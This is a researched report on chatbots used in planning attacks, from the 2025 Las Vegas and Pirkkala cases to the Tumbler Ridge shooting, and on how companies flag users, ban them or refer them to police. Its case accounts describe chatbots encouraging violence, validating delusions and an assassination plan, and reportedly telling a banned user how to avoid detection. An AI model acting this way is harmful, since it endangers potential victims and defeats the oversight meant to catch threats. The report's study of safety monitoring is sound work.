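# Chatbots in the planning of mass shootings and other attacks, and the calls for monitoring that followed

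## From a chat to a police report: how AI companies watch for threats

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer written questions on almost any subject. Since 2025, police files, court filings and press investigations have shown that several people used a chatbot while preparing attacks, including school and campus shootings, a stabbing and a vehicle explosion. There have been only a few such attacks, but they became a political issue in February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the press reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. Ministers, victims and newspapers have since asked what an AI company should do when a user appears dangerous.

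A conversation with a chatbot feels private because the user is not writing to another person, but the company stores it, and automated systems and human reviewers can read it, as Cheon, Joo and colleagues point out in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026). When a company reports a user to the police on its own initiative, it makes a referral. This differs from answering a warrant because the suspicion starts with the company rather than the police.

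ChatGPT had more than 800 million users and handled over 2.5 billion queries a day in the spring of 2026, according to OpenAI figures in Mother Jones (2026). Staff can read only a tiny fraction of those queries, so the company narrows them down in stages. This process, called escalation, starts with an automated flag and ends in a ban, a referral or no action.

### The steps of escalation

OpenAI has described its procedure in more detail than its competitors have. The procedure starts with proactive monitoring, in which software searches all conversations without waiting for a complaint. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools used, which include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known forbidden material. When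 one of these tools detects a possible breach of the rules, it flags the conversation or the account before any person has read anything.

A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange together with the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for closer study. For a serious breach, OpenAI bans the user by disabling the account, closing any others the same person holds and trying to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most enforcement for violence ends there, without involving anyone else.

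A smaller number of cases get an in-depth investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on the hard ones. If they conclude that the risk to others is imminent and credible, OpenAI notifies the police. This decision is separate from the decision to ban a user, so either can easily happen without the other. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), but the company gave no baseline for comparison.

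A case can drop out at any of these steps, usually without anyone outside the company knowing. The software may miss it. OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated the severity of content. It was referring to classifiers that block content in chats, but flags come from the same kind of tool. Threats on corporate accounts can also go unnoticed, because AI companies often sell these plans on the promise that they will look at a client's chats only in exceptional circumstances. An industry source told Mother Jones that the result is often "a total blind spot". OpenAI had more than nine million users on such plans.

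A company may also flag an account and then not act. In Fortune (2026), a legal scholar described a lawsuit alleging that Google flagged one man's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but neither restricted it nor cut it off before he killed himself. There may also be too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it receives.

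A ban only removes the account, and one threat assessor told Mother Jones that people often work around bans and carry on. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 after human review, then decided against a referral to the police. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt by OpenAI to limit its corporate risk. A referral does not guarantee effective action either. Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told the magazine that police had not reacted appropriately to many reports.

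### The referral threshold in 2025

A company's referral threshold is the level of risk it requires before it goes to the police. OpenAI's in 2025 was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The wording differs slightly in the company's August 2025 policy, which refers to an "imminent threat" and says only that reviewers "may" refer such a case. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Risk and planning are not quite the same test, since a person can pose a risk without having planned anything.

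OpenAI has not said which facts decide whether a case qualifies, so its words have to be read in their ordinary sense. "Credible" excludes fiction, jokes, role-play, angry exaggeration, and fantasies that the user has no evident means or will to act on. "Serious physical harm" excludes property damage, harassment and minor assaults.

The word "imminent" probably excludes the most cases, because it rules out attacks that have no date or are months away. Yet attackers often plan for a week or more. In a 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters who had opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013, 77% of those whose planning time investigators could establish had done so. A user in the early weeks of a plan does not pose an imminent risk in the usual sense of the word, although that is when the police would have the most time to act.

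The phrase "to others" excludes suicide and self-harm. OpenAI said it left these cases out to respect users' privacy, given how private conversations with ChatGPT are. Danger to oneself and danger to others are hard to separate in practice, because 48% of the shooters in the FBI study had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour before they attacked.

A case had to meet all of these conditions, so a believable plan for next year would fail, as would an implausible threat for tonight. By February 2026 OpenAI had loosened its criteria to allow for users who never mention a target, means or timing, which suggests that its reviewers had been looking for those details.

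### Information, encouragement and confession

To say that an attacker "used" a chatbot can mean several quite different things, and the remedy depends on which.

The chatbot may have supplied information, for instance about weapons, timing or the publicity an attack would bring. Refusing such requests is the remedy. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse instructions, tactics and planning help that could enable violence, but to answer factual, historical and educational questions without operational detail. However, a hunter, a novelist and an attacker can all ask the same question, and a message that looks harmless alone may look different when read with twenty others. A company can avoid guessing at motives by withholding information from a whole class of users. Rijo reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical weapons details from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent.

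In other cases, the chatbot may have encouraged the user. Refusing requests does little to prevent this, because the user may not be asking for anything. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) draws on real cases, including that of a 21-year-old man in the United Kingdom who exchanged thousands of messages with an AI "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. In one case, the chatbot validated a plan to assassinate someone and treated it as a shared mission. The paper also lists a family's lawsuit alleging that a chatbot told a teenager it was "reasonable" to kill parents who had limited screen time.

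There is some evidence on how often this happens, but only from users who had developed delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes their conversations with chatbots. When these users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for encouragement, 33.3% in one passage and 17% in another, where the category is "encouraging or facilitating violence". On either figure, encouragement was at least as common as discouragement, though neither figure can be generalized to ordinary users.

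To keep chatbots from encouraging violence, companies need to redesign the models so that they stop agreeing with whatever they read. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. It has since tested short "safety summaries" that give the model safety-relevant context. On GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI measured a 52% improvement in safe responses in cases of harm to others.

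The last possibility is that the user only tells the chatbot that they intend to attack. In September 2026, as Cheon and colleagues recount, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. The arrest does not establish that she meant it. If she did, a chatbot could have declined to help and urged her to talk to someone, but only a report would have warned the people in the sheriff's office.

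A single long conversation can contain all of this, and the remedies may then interfere with each other. If a company spots the danger and refuses to help or bans the user, the user can take the same plan to a competitor's chatbot, where the first company can no longer see it.

### Leakage

Police and psychologists who work in threat assessment, the practice of judging whether a particular person is moving towards an attack, have studied confessions of this kind for decades. They use the term "leakage" for an attacker's disclosure of violent intent to others before the attack. The FBI's definition includes hints, boasts and fantasies that may signal a coming act of violence, whether or not the person meant to reveal anything.

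Around half of attackers leak their intent beforehand. In the FBI study, 56% did, including seven of the eight shooters aged 17 or younger and 51% of the adults. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, found leakage by 79 of 170 perpetrators (46.5%) in the United States between 1966 and 2019, including 12 of the 13 who attacked primary and secondary schools. The earlier studies they review give higher figures, from 58% of 115 public mass shooters to 87% in a study of the 15 deadliest shootings. Samples and definitions differ too much to settle on one number.

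Much of what attackers let slip was vague. Of the 79 who leaked in the sample of Peterson and colleagues, 44 had spoken only of violence in general and never of a shooting. Remarks like those would have had little chance of meeting OpenAI's threshold of 2025. The people who heard them seldom passed them on, either. The FBI found no bystander who had reported leakage to the police, and suggested that people feared overreacting or did not know what the police would do. (Someone had gone to the police about 41% of the shooters, over other worrying behaviour.)

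The usual definitions of leakage require a third party, which leaves open whether a message to a chatbot counts. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review, uses a wider term, "leaking", that also includes behaviour such as preparations and an interest in past attacks. The behaviour counts only if other people who might disapprove could observe it in time to intervene. A chatbot is not such a person, but a company's reviewers are if a flag brings the conversation to them. Mother Jones, drawing on interviews with five leading threat assessors, treats chats as an expansion of leakage, with the large difference that only the company can see them, while anyone can notice and report an alarming public post on social media.

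The researchers started with people who had attacked and looked at what they had said beforehand, so these percentages show very little about how many people say such things and never attack. The FBI warned against treating the behaviours in its study as predictive. Because attackers are a tiny share of users, most people who alarm a reviewer will never hurt anyone.

### Permission and duty

If a company sees something worrying, whether it may tell the police and whether it must are separate legal questions.

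In the United States, the federal Stored Communications Act protects the confidentiality of stored emails and messages. The police generally need a warrant to obtain the content, and a provider may volunteer it only under listed exceptions. One exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), allows emergency disclosure without a court order. A provider may give a government body communications relating to an emergency if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. The police may ask for the disclosure, or the company may make it unprompted, in which case it is also a referral. The Act does not require disclosure, so a provider that sees a danger and stays silent has not broken it. Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act covers chatbot companies.

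Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA, has a similar structure. Under section 7(3), an organisation may disclose personal information without the person's knowledge or consent only if one of the listed grounds applies. Paragraph (d) lets it give information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law, including one that "is about to be committed". Paragraph (e) lets it inform anyone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. A company that relies on (e) must tell the person concerned in writing without delay, which could alert someone who is planning an attack.

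Neither paragraph requires serious physical harm, so Canadian law could have allowed some referrals that OpenAI's own threshold ruled out. Paragraph (i) covers disclosure "required by law". It does not create a duty to report, but another statute could.

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to make a referral. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, for example, online providers in the United States must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know of it, whether or not the case is urgent. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* found no comparable duty for AI companies in Canada to report threats of violence in chats, although banks must flag transactions linked to money laundering. Courts might instead impose an obligation through the duty to warn, under which negligence law can require someone who knows of a danger to protect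 the person it threatens. The legal scholar writing in Fortune considers it unresolved whether this duty applies to AI companies.

Where the law allows disclosure to police but does not require it, each company sets its own rules. Cheon and colleagues compared 27 public documents from six American companies in October 2026. Only OpenAI limited referrals to risks to life or physical safety, and that holds only if its safety notice is read as overriding its broader privacy policy. It was also the only company to state that humans decide whether to make a referral. Anthropic's documents allow disclosure over serious harm to people or property, while Google's and xAI's do not name the police as a recipient.

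Replacing these policies with a law would not be simple. Emily Laidlaw, research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026) that the police should hear about real safety concerns even when the threat is not imminent. She also said that the police lack the capacity to receive every suspicion, and that a legal minimum would probably be close to the policy OpenAI said it already had.

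## The Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion and other attacks of 2025

On 1 January 2025, a 37-year-old US Army soldier parked a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself, and the fuel and fireworks in the back exploded. Nobody else died. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was barely damaged, the Associated Press reported in *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025).

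Police announced on 7 January that the soldier had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reports that Sheriff Kevin McMahill, speaking at a news conference, called the use of generative AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build "a particular device". The soldier had asked about explosives, ammunition and the legality of fireworks. *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that chat logs OpenAI gave the police also included questions about where to buy supplies along his route and how to get a phone without giving personal details.

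These were all requests for information, and none of the messages made public announced an attack. OpenAI therefore probably would not have called the police even if a reviewer had read them in time. Even the question about phones, the hardest to explain innocently, falls well short of a "credible and imminent risk".

In a reply quoted by The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had in this case given "information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

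OpenAI looked at the soldier's chats only after the police named him, days after the explosion. An OpenAI investigator then checked whether he had used ChatGPT and found questions from five days before the attack. No public evidence shows that his account had been flagged earlier. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, said that while he was there the team mostly contacted the police about child sexual abuse material.

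Later in 2025 OpenAI set up AutoInvestigator, a channel on its internal messaging platform where staff receive alerts about users who seem to be moving towards something dangerous. An employee described it to the New York Times that October. It is unclear whether the Las Vegas case prompted it. The company said this monitoring system flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June.

### The first calls for action

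McMahill said his department was sharing what it had learned with other law enforcement agencies. He is not known to have asked OpenAI to do anything. Experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was concerning, but many thought policy was lagging behind the technology.

No proposal for a reporting duty has come to light from the weeks after the explosion. The closest measure in Congress that year was H.R. 1736, a bill about terrorist groups. The U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1736* describes the use of generative AI by foreign terrorist organisations as a poorly understood threat. The House passed the bill by voice vote on 19 November 2025, and it went to a Senate committee the next day, according to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment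 Act* (2025). A Senate version introduced in June 2026 would require the Department of Homeland Security to publish a yearly assessment of how designated terrorist organisations use AI, according to Sen. Rick Scott's office in *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026). The assessment would not cover a soldier acting alone.

In September 2025, parents testified at a Senate hearing about the dangers of ChatGPT to young users. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025) reports that Senator Josh Hawley then sent OpenAI a letter demanding documents. The letter concerned harm to these young users, rather than harm that users might do to others.

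Marple first called for a reporting duty in 2026, after Tumbler Ridge. He wanted chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do, and thought the police rather than company staff should decide which threats were credible. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that this could make things worse. If the law made companies search on behalf of the police, courts might treat them as government agents, and their investigations could then count as unreasonable searches under the US Constitution. Companies can currently investigate their own users without that problem.

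### Two attacks in May 2025

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Hernandez (2025) reported in *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* that four other people were injured and that investigators believed the bomber was the only person killed.

The evidence of chatbot use comes from a criminal complaint against another man, whom prosecutors accused of sending the bomber chemicals for explosives. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarizes the affidavit filed with the complaint. Records from an AI chat application showed that, three days before the alleged supplier came to stay with him, the bomber had researched how to make powerful explosions. This was about 22 January, two weeks after the Las Vegas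 news conference and almost four months before the bombing.

Prosecutors did not name the application. *Incident 1104*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the bombing, attributes the chatbot research to both men, but the Justice Department attributes it only to the bomber, and a complaint contains only allegations.

Officials showed little interest in the chatbot. The Justice Department's press release quotes the attorney general, the US attorney in Los Angeles and two senior FBI officials, none of whom mentioned AI. One FBI official asked the public for information, but nobody asked AI companies to do anything. The authorities already had someone to prosecute, and the chemicals he had allegedly shipped contributed more obviously to a bomb than a chat log did.

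Three days after the bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. Before the attack, he sent a newspaper a short manifesto in which he wrote that he had prepared for six months and used ChatGPT. Solea (2025), in *Prompted to Harm*, considered it plausible but unconfirmed that ChatGPT had helped structure his list of steps for the day.

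The later court case gave firmer evidence. *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*, from Yle, reported that police found he had made hundreds of searches with AI, on subjects including anatomy, mass killings, police procedures, hiding evidence and manifestos. Yle did not name the AI product, but according to Mother Jones, CNN reported from court documents that he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months.

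Later in 2025, the district court convicted him of three attempted murders. It imposed no punishment because a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible, but it ordered him to pay the victims about 39,600 euros. The health authorities placed him in involuntary psychiatric care.

Of the three attacks, Pirkkala probably offered the most evidence for monitoring to detect, because the boy asked hundreds of questions over several months, including some about school shootings and hiding evidence. The requirement that a threat be "imminent" would still have been an obstacle for most of that time.

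The stabbing led two researchers to write about AI and extremism within weeks. Solea called for "proactive monitoring of existing AI tools and products", which seems to mean testing the products rather than searching users' conversations, since the example given is assessing prompts that violent people could exploit. In *AI at the Centre*, Baumgartner (2025) recommended limits on access to the most powerful models, tests against extremist prompts before release, and laws requiring safety standards and risk audits. Neither researcher proposed requiring companies to report users to the police.

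OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the boy's use of ChatGPT when Baumgartner wrote in July 2025. It had still not commented by April 2026, when Mother Jones asked about the case and got no answer. The AI Incident Database was also slow to record the Pirkkala stabbing. Its entry, *Incident 1489* (2026), dates from a year after the attack. The same page links to an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich, in which the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT and seriously injured three five-year-old boys.

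Police also foiled at least one plot, arresting a 17-year-old in France who was allegedly planning terrorist attacks and had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to the OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025). The teenager and his lawyer confirmed that the chatbot had played a part. The OECD's account is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weaker evidence than the Finnish court case.

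### The killing of Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found 83-year-old Suzanne Adams and her 56-year-old son dead in the home they shared. The son had killed her and then himself. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. He had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online.

In those conversations, ChatGPT agreed with him, put his risk of delusion at "near zero" and encouraged him to test whether his mother was a spy. When he described the supposed poisoning, it told him this was a "betrayal", according to Mother Jones. Accounts of the chats describe ChatGPT reinforcing a false belief about the victim, but not helping him plan to kill her. Some headlines still called this the first case in which a chatbot had convinced someone to commit murder.

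His history makes it hard to tell how much difference ChatGPT made. Police reports going back to 2018 describe problems with alcohol, suicide threats and suicide attempts. The same difficulty arises in a case from Maine earlier that year, in which a man killed his wife after coming to believe that she was part machine. A state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day, but such heavy use might feed a delusion or be a symptom of one.

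The Adams case is a poor fit for a system that looks for people planning violence. Adams's son wrote as someone who feared an attack, so a reviewer might have seen a frightened man in need of psychiatric help rather than a danger to his mother. He had also posted many of the chats on YouTube and Instagram, so people outside OpenAI could see the warning signs too.

Critics complained that ChatGPT had echoed and strengthened the killer's delusions, and in December 2025 the executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI on those grounds. Mother Jones described the suit as apparently the first to claim that ChatGPT had encouraged a murder. The complaint was mainly about how ChatGPT behaved, which a report to the police would not have corrected. By contrast, the usual objection that chatbots supply information did apply to a case in Wales that October, in which an 18-year-old asked the chatbot of the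 Chinese company DeepSeek about weapons before murdering his mother.

### Why the reaction was mild

These cases caused far less anger than the cases of 2026. As a rough measure, the AI Incident Database had collected 13 reports on Pirkkala and 45 on Tumbler Ridge, although its editors choose what to include.

OpenAI's statement on Las Vegas suggests that the attackers could have found the same information elsewhere. This is plausible for a special forces soldier asking about fireworks and ammunition, but less so for people who could not have put a plan together alone. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that chatbots let vulnerable people produce in minutes an action plan they would otherwise have been "incapable of assembling".

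Even where the information was publicly available, that affects whether ChatGPT should have answered and has little to do with whether OpenAI should have told anyone, because a question can reveal a plan wherever the answer can be found. Marple observed that a conversation with a chatbot contains far more context than a search query, which makes a real threat easier to recognise in some ways. The Tumbler Ridge outcry also began before any of the attacker's chats were public, so people cannot have been reacting mainly to the information ChatGPT had supplied.

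The number of victims surely mattered. In Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala, the only people who died were two of the attackers, whereas the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people. The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and drew little attention to chatbots at the time. The suspect's ChatGPT conversations became public only a year later, and Florida's attorney general then announced an investigation of OpenAI. Two deaths were apparently enough to prompt an investigation once people could read the chats, but Tumbler Ridge had already made the subject political, so the comparison does not settle how much the death toll counts.

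These attacks also drew attention in 2025 for other reasons. Reporters in Las Vegas could write about a decorated soldier, a Tesla and a hotel bearing the president-elect's name, and investigators spent days trying to work out whether the soldier meant to make a political point. In Pirkkala, much of the discussion was about misogyny, because the boy had deliberately targeted girls.

The early cases differ from Tumbler Ridge mainly in that nobody could show that a company had known of the danger. OpenAI found the Las Vegas chats after the explosion, and the public did not know which company's chatbot the Palm Springs bomber had used. Software may have flagged these users without the public learning of it, since companies rarely disclose flags and OpenAI has stayed silent about Pirkkala. But without a known flag, critics could not point to a warning that a company had ignored.

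As far as anyone knows, the 2025 attackers' chats were not flagged, and no company decided against reporting them. At Tumbler Ridge, the attacker's messages were flagged, and OpenAI employees discussed calling the police, but company leaders decided against it. Comparing the cases therefore cannot show whether the flag or the decision matters more in provoking criticism. The decision probably does, because a missed flag can pass for a technical failure, whereas people had read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages and chosen what to do. In February 2026, British Columbia's premier spoke of his anger and said that OpenAI appeared to have had a chance to prevent the deaths.

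## The Tumbler Ridge school shooting

Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker lived, is a small mountain community more than 1,000 kilometres northeast of Vancouver. Its secondary school has 175 students, according to Johnson (2026), in *Washington resident charged with conspiracy in Canada school shooting is ordered detained*.

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's part comes from the company's statements, newspaper reports about its staff, and lawsuits brought by survivors, victims' relatives and the British Columbia government. These accounts largely agree on the order of events but differ sharply on motives. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

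### The flag and the ban of June 2025

Over several days in June 2025, the future attacker described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. Her account was flagged by OpenAI's systems that scan for misuse, including possible furthering of violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether the case warranted a referral, O'Leary later told Canada's AI minister. OpenAI decided that the future attacker had broken the rules and banned her account.

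About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Decoder. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

The plaintiffs allege that the recommendation came from OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team, a unit of threat-assessment and counterterrorism specialists, and that the company rejected it twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). This version is more damaging than the Journal's because managers would have overruled the people OpenAI employed to make this kind of judgment, rather than chosen between colleagues who may have disagreed. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, but only its internal records could show which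 version is closer to the truth.

It is also unclear how much the reviewers read. O'Leary wrote only that the decision rested on "what we could see at that time". The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT had engaged with the user's fantasies of mass violence for more than a year before the shooting, which means the conversations began at least four months before the flag. If so, reviewers who read only the messages from June saw a few days of a preoccupation that had lasted for months.

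The plaintiffs allege that the user had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, so the reviewers may have known where to send the police.

### Why OpenAI's leaders decided against a referral

OpenAI says the case fell below the referral threshold because its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning". This is believable, since the attack was eight months away and OpenAI has since told the court that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any of the plaintiffs. In June, someone describing shootings without a place or a date would not have looked like an imminent danger, even if she was already serious about carrying one out.

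OpenAI may therefore have applied its rule correctly, in which case the rule was the problem. O'Leary came close to conceding this in February 2026, when she wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria. Under those criteria, what the reviewers could see in June 2025 would have been enough for a referral.

OpenAI might have made the referral before the attack if it had reviewed old cases when it changed its criteria. O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after the shooting, dates the work on new criteria to "several months ago", so the company had probably begun to loosen its threshold before the attack. According to Diab's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, it promised the Canadian government that it would review old cases under the new criteria only in March 2026, after the shooting.

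OpenAI also gave a reason unrelated to the threshold. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that represents plaintiffs, the company told the Globe and Mail that referring users to police too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. The concern is reasonable as general policy, but it is weaker in this case because police had already been to the attacker's home several times. OpenAI, however, had no obvious way of knowing that.

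The plaintiffs believe OpenAI was protecting itself. They argue that reporting to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) would have meant handing over logs of ChatGPT coaching a teenager through mass murder, which would have had severe consequences for OpenAI's liability and valuation. OpenAI denies that its valuation, public image or planned stock market listing influenced the decision not to report, and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved.

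The timing weakens the plaintiffs' theory. Several of the worst exchanges they quote took place on a second account, after OpenAI had decided against a referral, so fear of those exchanges cannot explain the decision. The first account may have contained embarrassing material too, but the plaintiffs are still inferring the motive. Internal messages from June 2025 would be much better evidence of the motive than the chat logs.

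### The second account

The plaintiffs say that soon after the ban, she signed in to ChatGPT with another account and went on discussing mass murder for months, as reported in *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

OpenAI's system for finding banned users who came back failed to detect the shooter's second account. The company discovered it only after the RCMP had released her name, The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). O'Leary promised better detection but did not explain why the system had missed her.

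The plaintiffs allege that she told ChatGPT from her second account that her previous one had been shut down for violent content, and that ChatGPT responded with advice on how to avoid detection. Proactive monitoring could in principle have picked up her message, which described exactly the kind of user OpenAI was trying to keep out.

Nothing made public so far shows that the second account was flagged or that anyone at OpenAI read it before the attack. OpenAI's leaders seem not to have known that this account existed, so the failure differs from the one in June, when they knew about the first account and chose not to call the police.

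The ban may even have made her harder to watch, because she could tell from it that OpenAI had noticed her, while nobody outside the company was alerted. If OpenAI had referred her to the police before or at the same time as the ban, they would have had a name to follow up even if the company lost track of her.

OpenAI says that after a series of safety-minded replies from ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025, she complained about the newer version and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post based on court papers and a TechCrunch report. If she did switch, a competitor may hold part of the record. The plaintiffs quote a ChatGPT conversation from the day of the attack, so she had not stopped using it entirely.

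### The attack and OpenAI's contact with the police

On 10 February 2026, the shooter killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school, where she killed five children aged 12 and 13 and an educational assistant before killing herself. She killed eight people and wounded 27, the Associated Press reported on 8 December 2026. Some early reports gave the number of wounded as about 25.

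OpenAI employees contacted the RCMP after learning of the shooting with information about the attacker and her use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, an Associated Press report carried by AM 920 The Answer. RCMP spokesman Staff Sergeant Kris Clark later confirmed that the company had reached out "after the incident". He said investigators were reviewing the content of electronic devices, as well as social media and other online activity, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*.

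The public learned about the ban from the Wall Street Journal ten days after the attack. Federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary's letter disclosed the second account, which the company said it had reported to the police as soon as it found it.

OpenAI was less forthcoming with the provincial government. When British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the province's lawsuit in September 2026, she said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

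### What the chat logs are said to show

For most of 2026, the public debated the case without seeing the chats. OpenAI asked a federal court in San Francisco to keep them sealed, citing the RCMP investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three grounds on 3 December. She noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province, itself a plaintiff, opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling leaves open whether companies need the Act's emergency exception to voluntarily give a user's chats to the police.

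Corley allowed redactions of specific operational guidance on weapons and of references to third parties. On 8 December, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint with quotations from the logs. The complete logs were still not public, so outsiders could read only what the plaintiffs had selected.

Some of the quotations concern weapons, including help with a piece of equipment that the attacker is believed to have used, and others concern ways to increase the number of deaths. On the day of the attack, she discussed timing with ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs say its reply was the last message it sent her.

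ChatGPT also allegedly wrote an imitation news story and an encyclopedia entry based on the shooter's wish to kill, and told her that a high death toll would make her notorious. These texts would not have helped her carry out an attack, but they may have made the idea more attractive by letting her read about herself as a famous killer.

The shooter had also played out the attack scenario dozens of times in her exchanges with ChatGPT, according to court documents described in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026).

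If the quotations are fair, this user received both information and encouragement from ChatGPT while revealing her state of mind to it. The alleged help with equipment has the clearest connection to the attack, because it concerned a physical object rather than her mood. The advice on timing probably mattered less, since anyone in a small town can learn its school's routines. The effect of the fantasies is the hardest to judge. More than a year of rehearsal may have brought her closer to violence, or she may have rehearsed because she was already moving toward violence, and it is impossible to tell which from the logs alone.

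### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the attack an "unspeakable tragedy" when the amended complaint came out, and said the company would keep working with governments and the police. Altman had apologized in April for the failure to alert them.

In its motion to dismiss the lawsuits, the company argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. The company also disputes the plaintiffs' claim that updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier to obtain, and cites her complaint about the new version as evidence that the safeguards were frustrating her.

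Selective quotation is a fair worry while the full logs are sealed, because the amended complaint shows the worst replies without any refusals that may have come before or after them. But the figures do not contradict the quotations, since more than 10,000 messages could include both 1,800 refusals and a great deal of help. A user who keeps asking needs only some of her requests to succeed. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI's defence does not necessarily deny that the chatbot behaved as the plaintiffs describe.

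OpenAI's reported totals do not show how many refusals concerned violence or how they were divided between the two accounts. If many concerned violence, the model was repeatedly detecting dangerous requests from the same person. One refusal means little, but hundreds might have been a reason for someone to review the account.

OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT's replies does not address the complaint that the company should have called the police. Even if ChatGPT had refused every violent request, the employees who read the messages in June 2025 would still have had to decide whether to report them. And if OpenAI had called the police that month, ChatGPT could still have given harmful answers to her on the second account, unless the police had intervened effectively by then.

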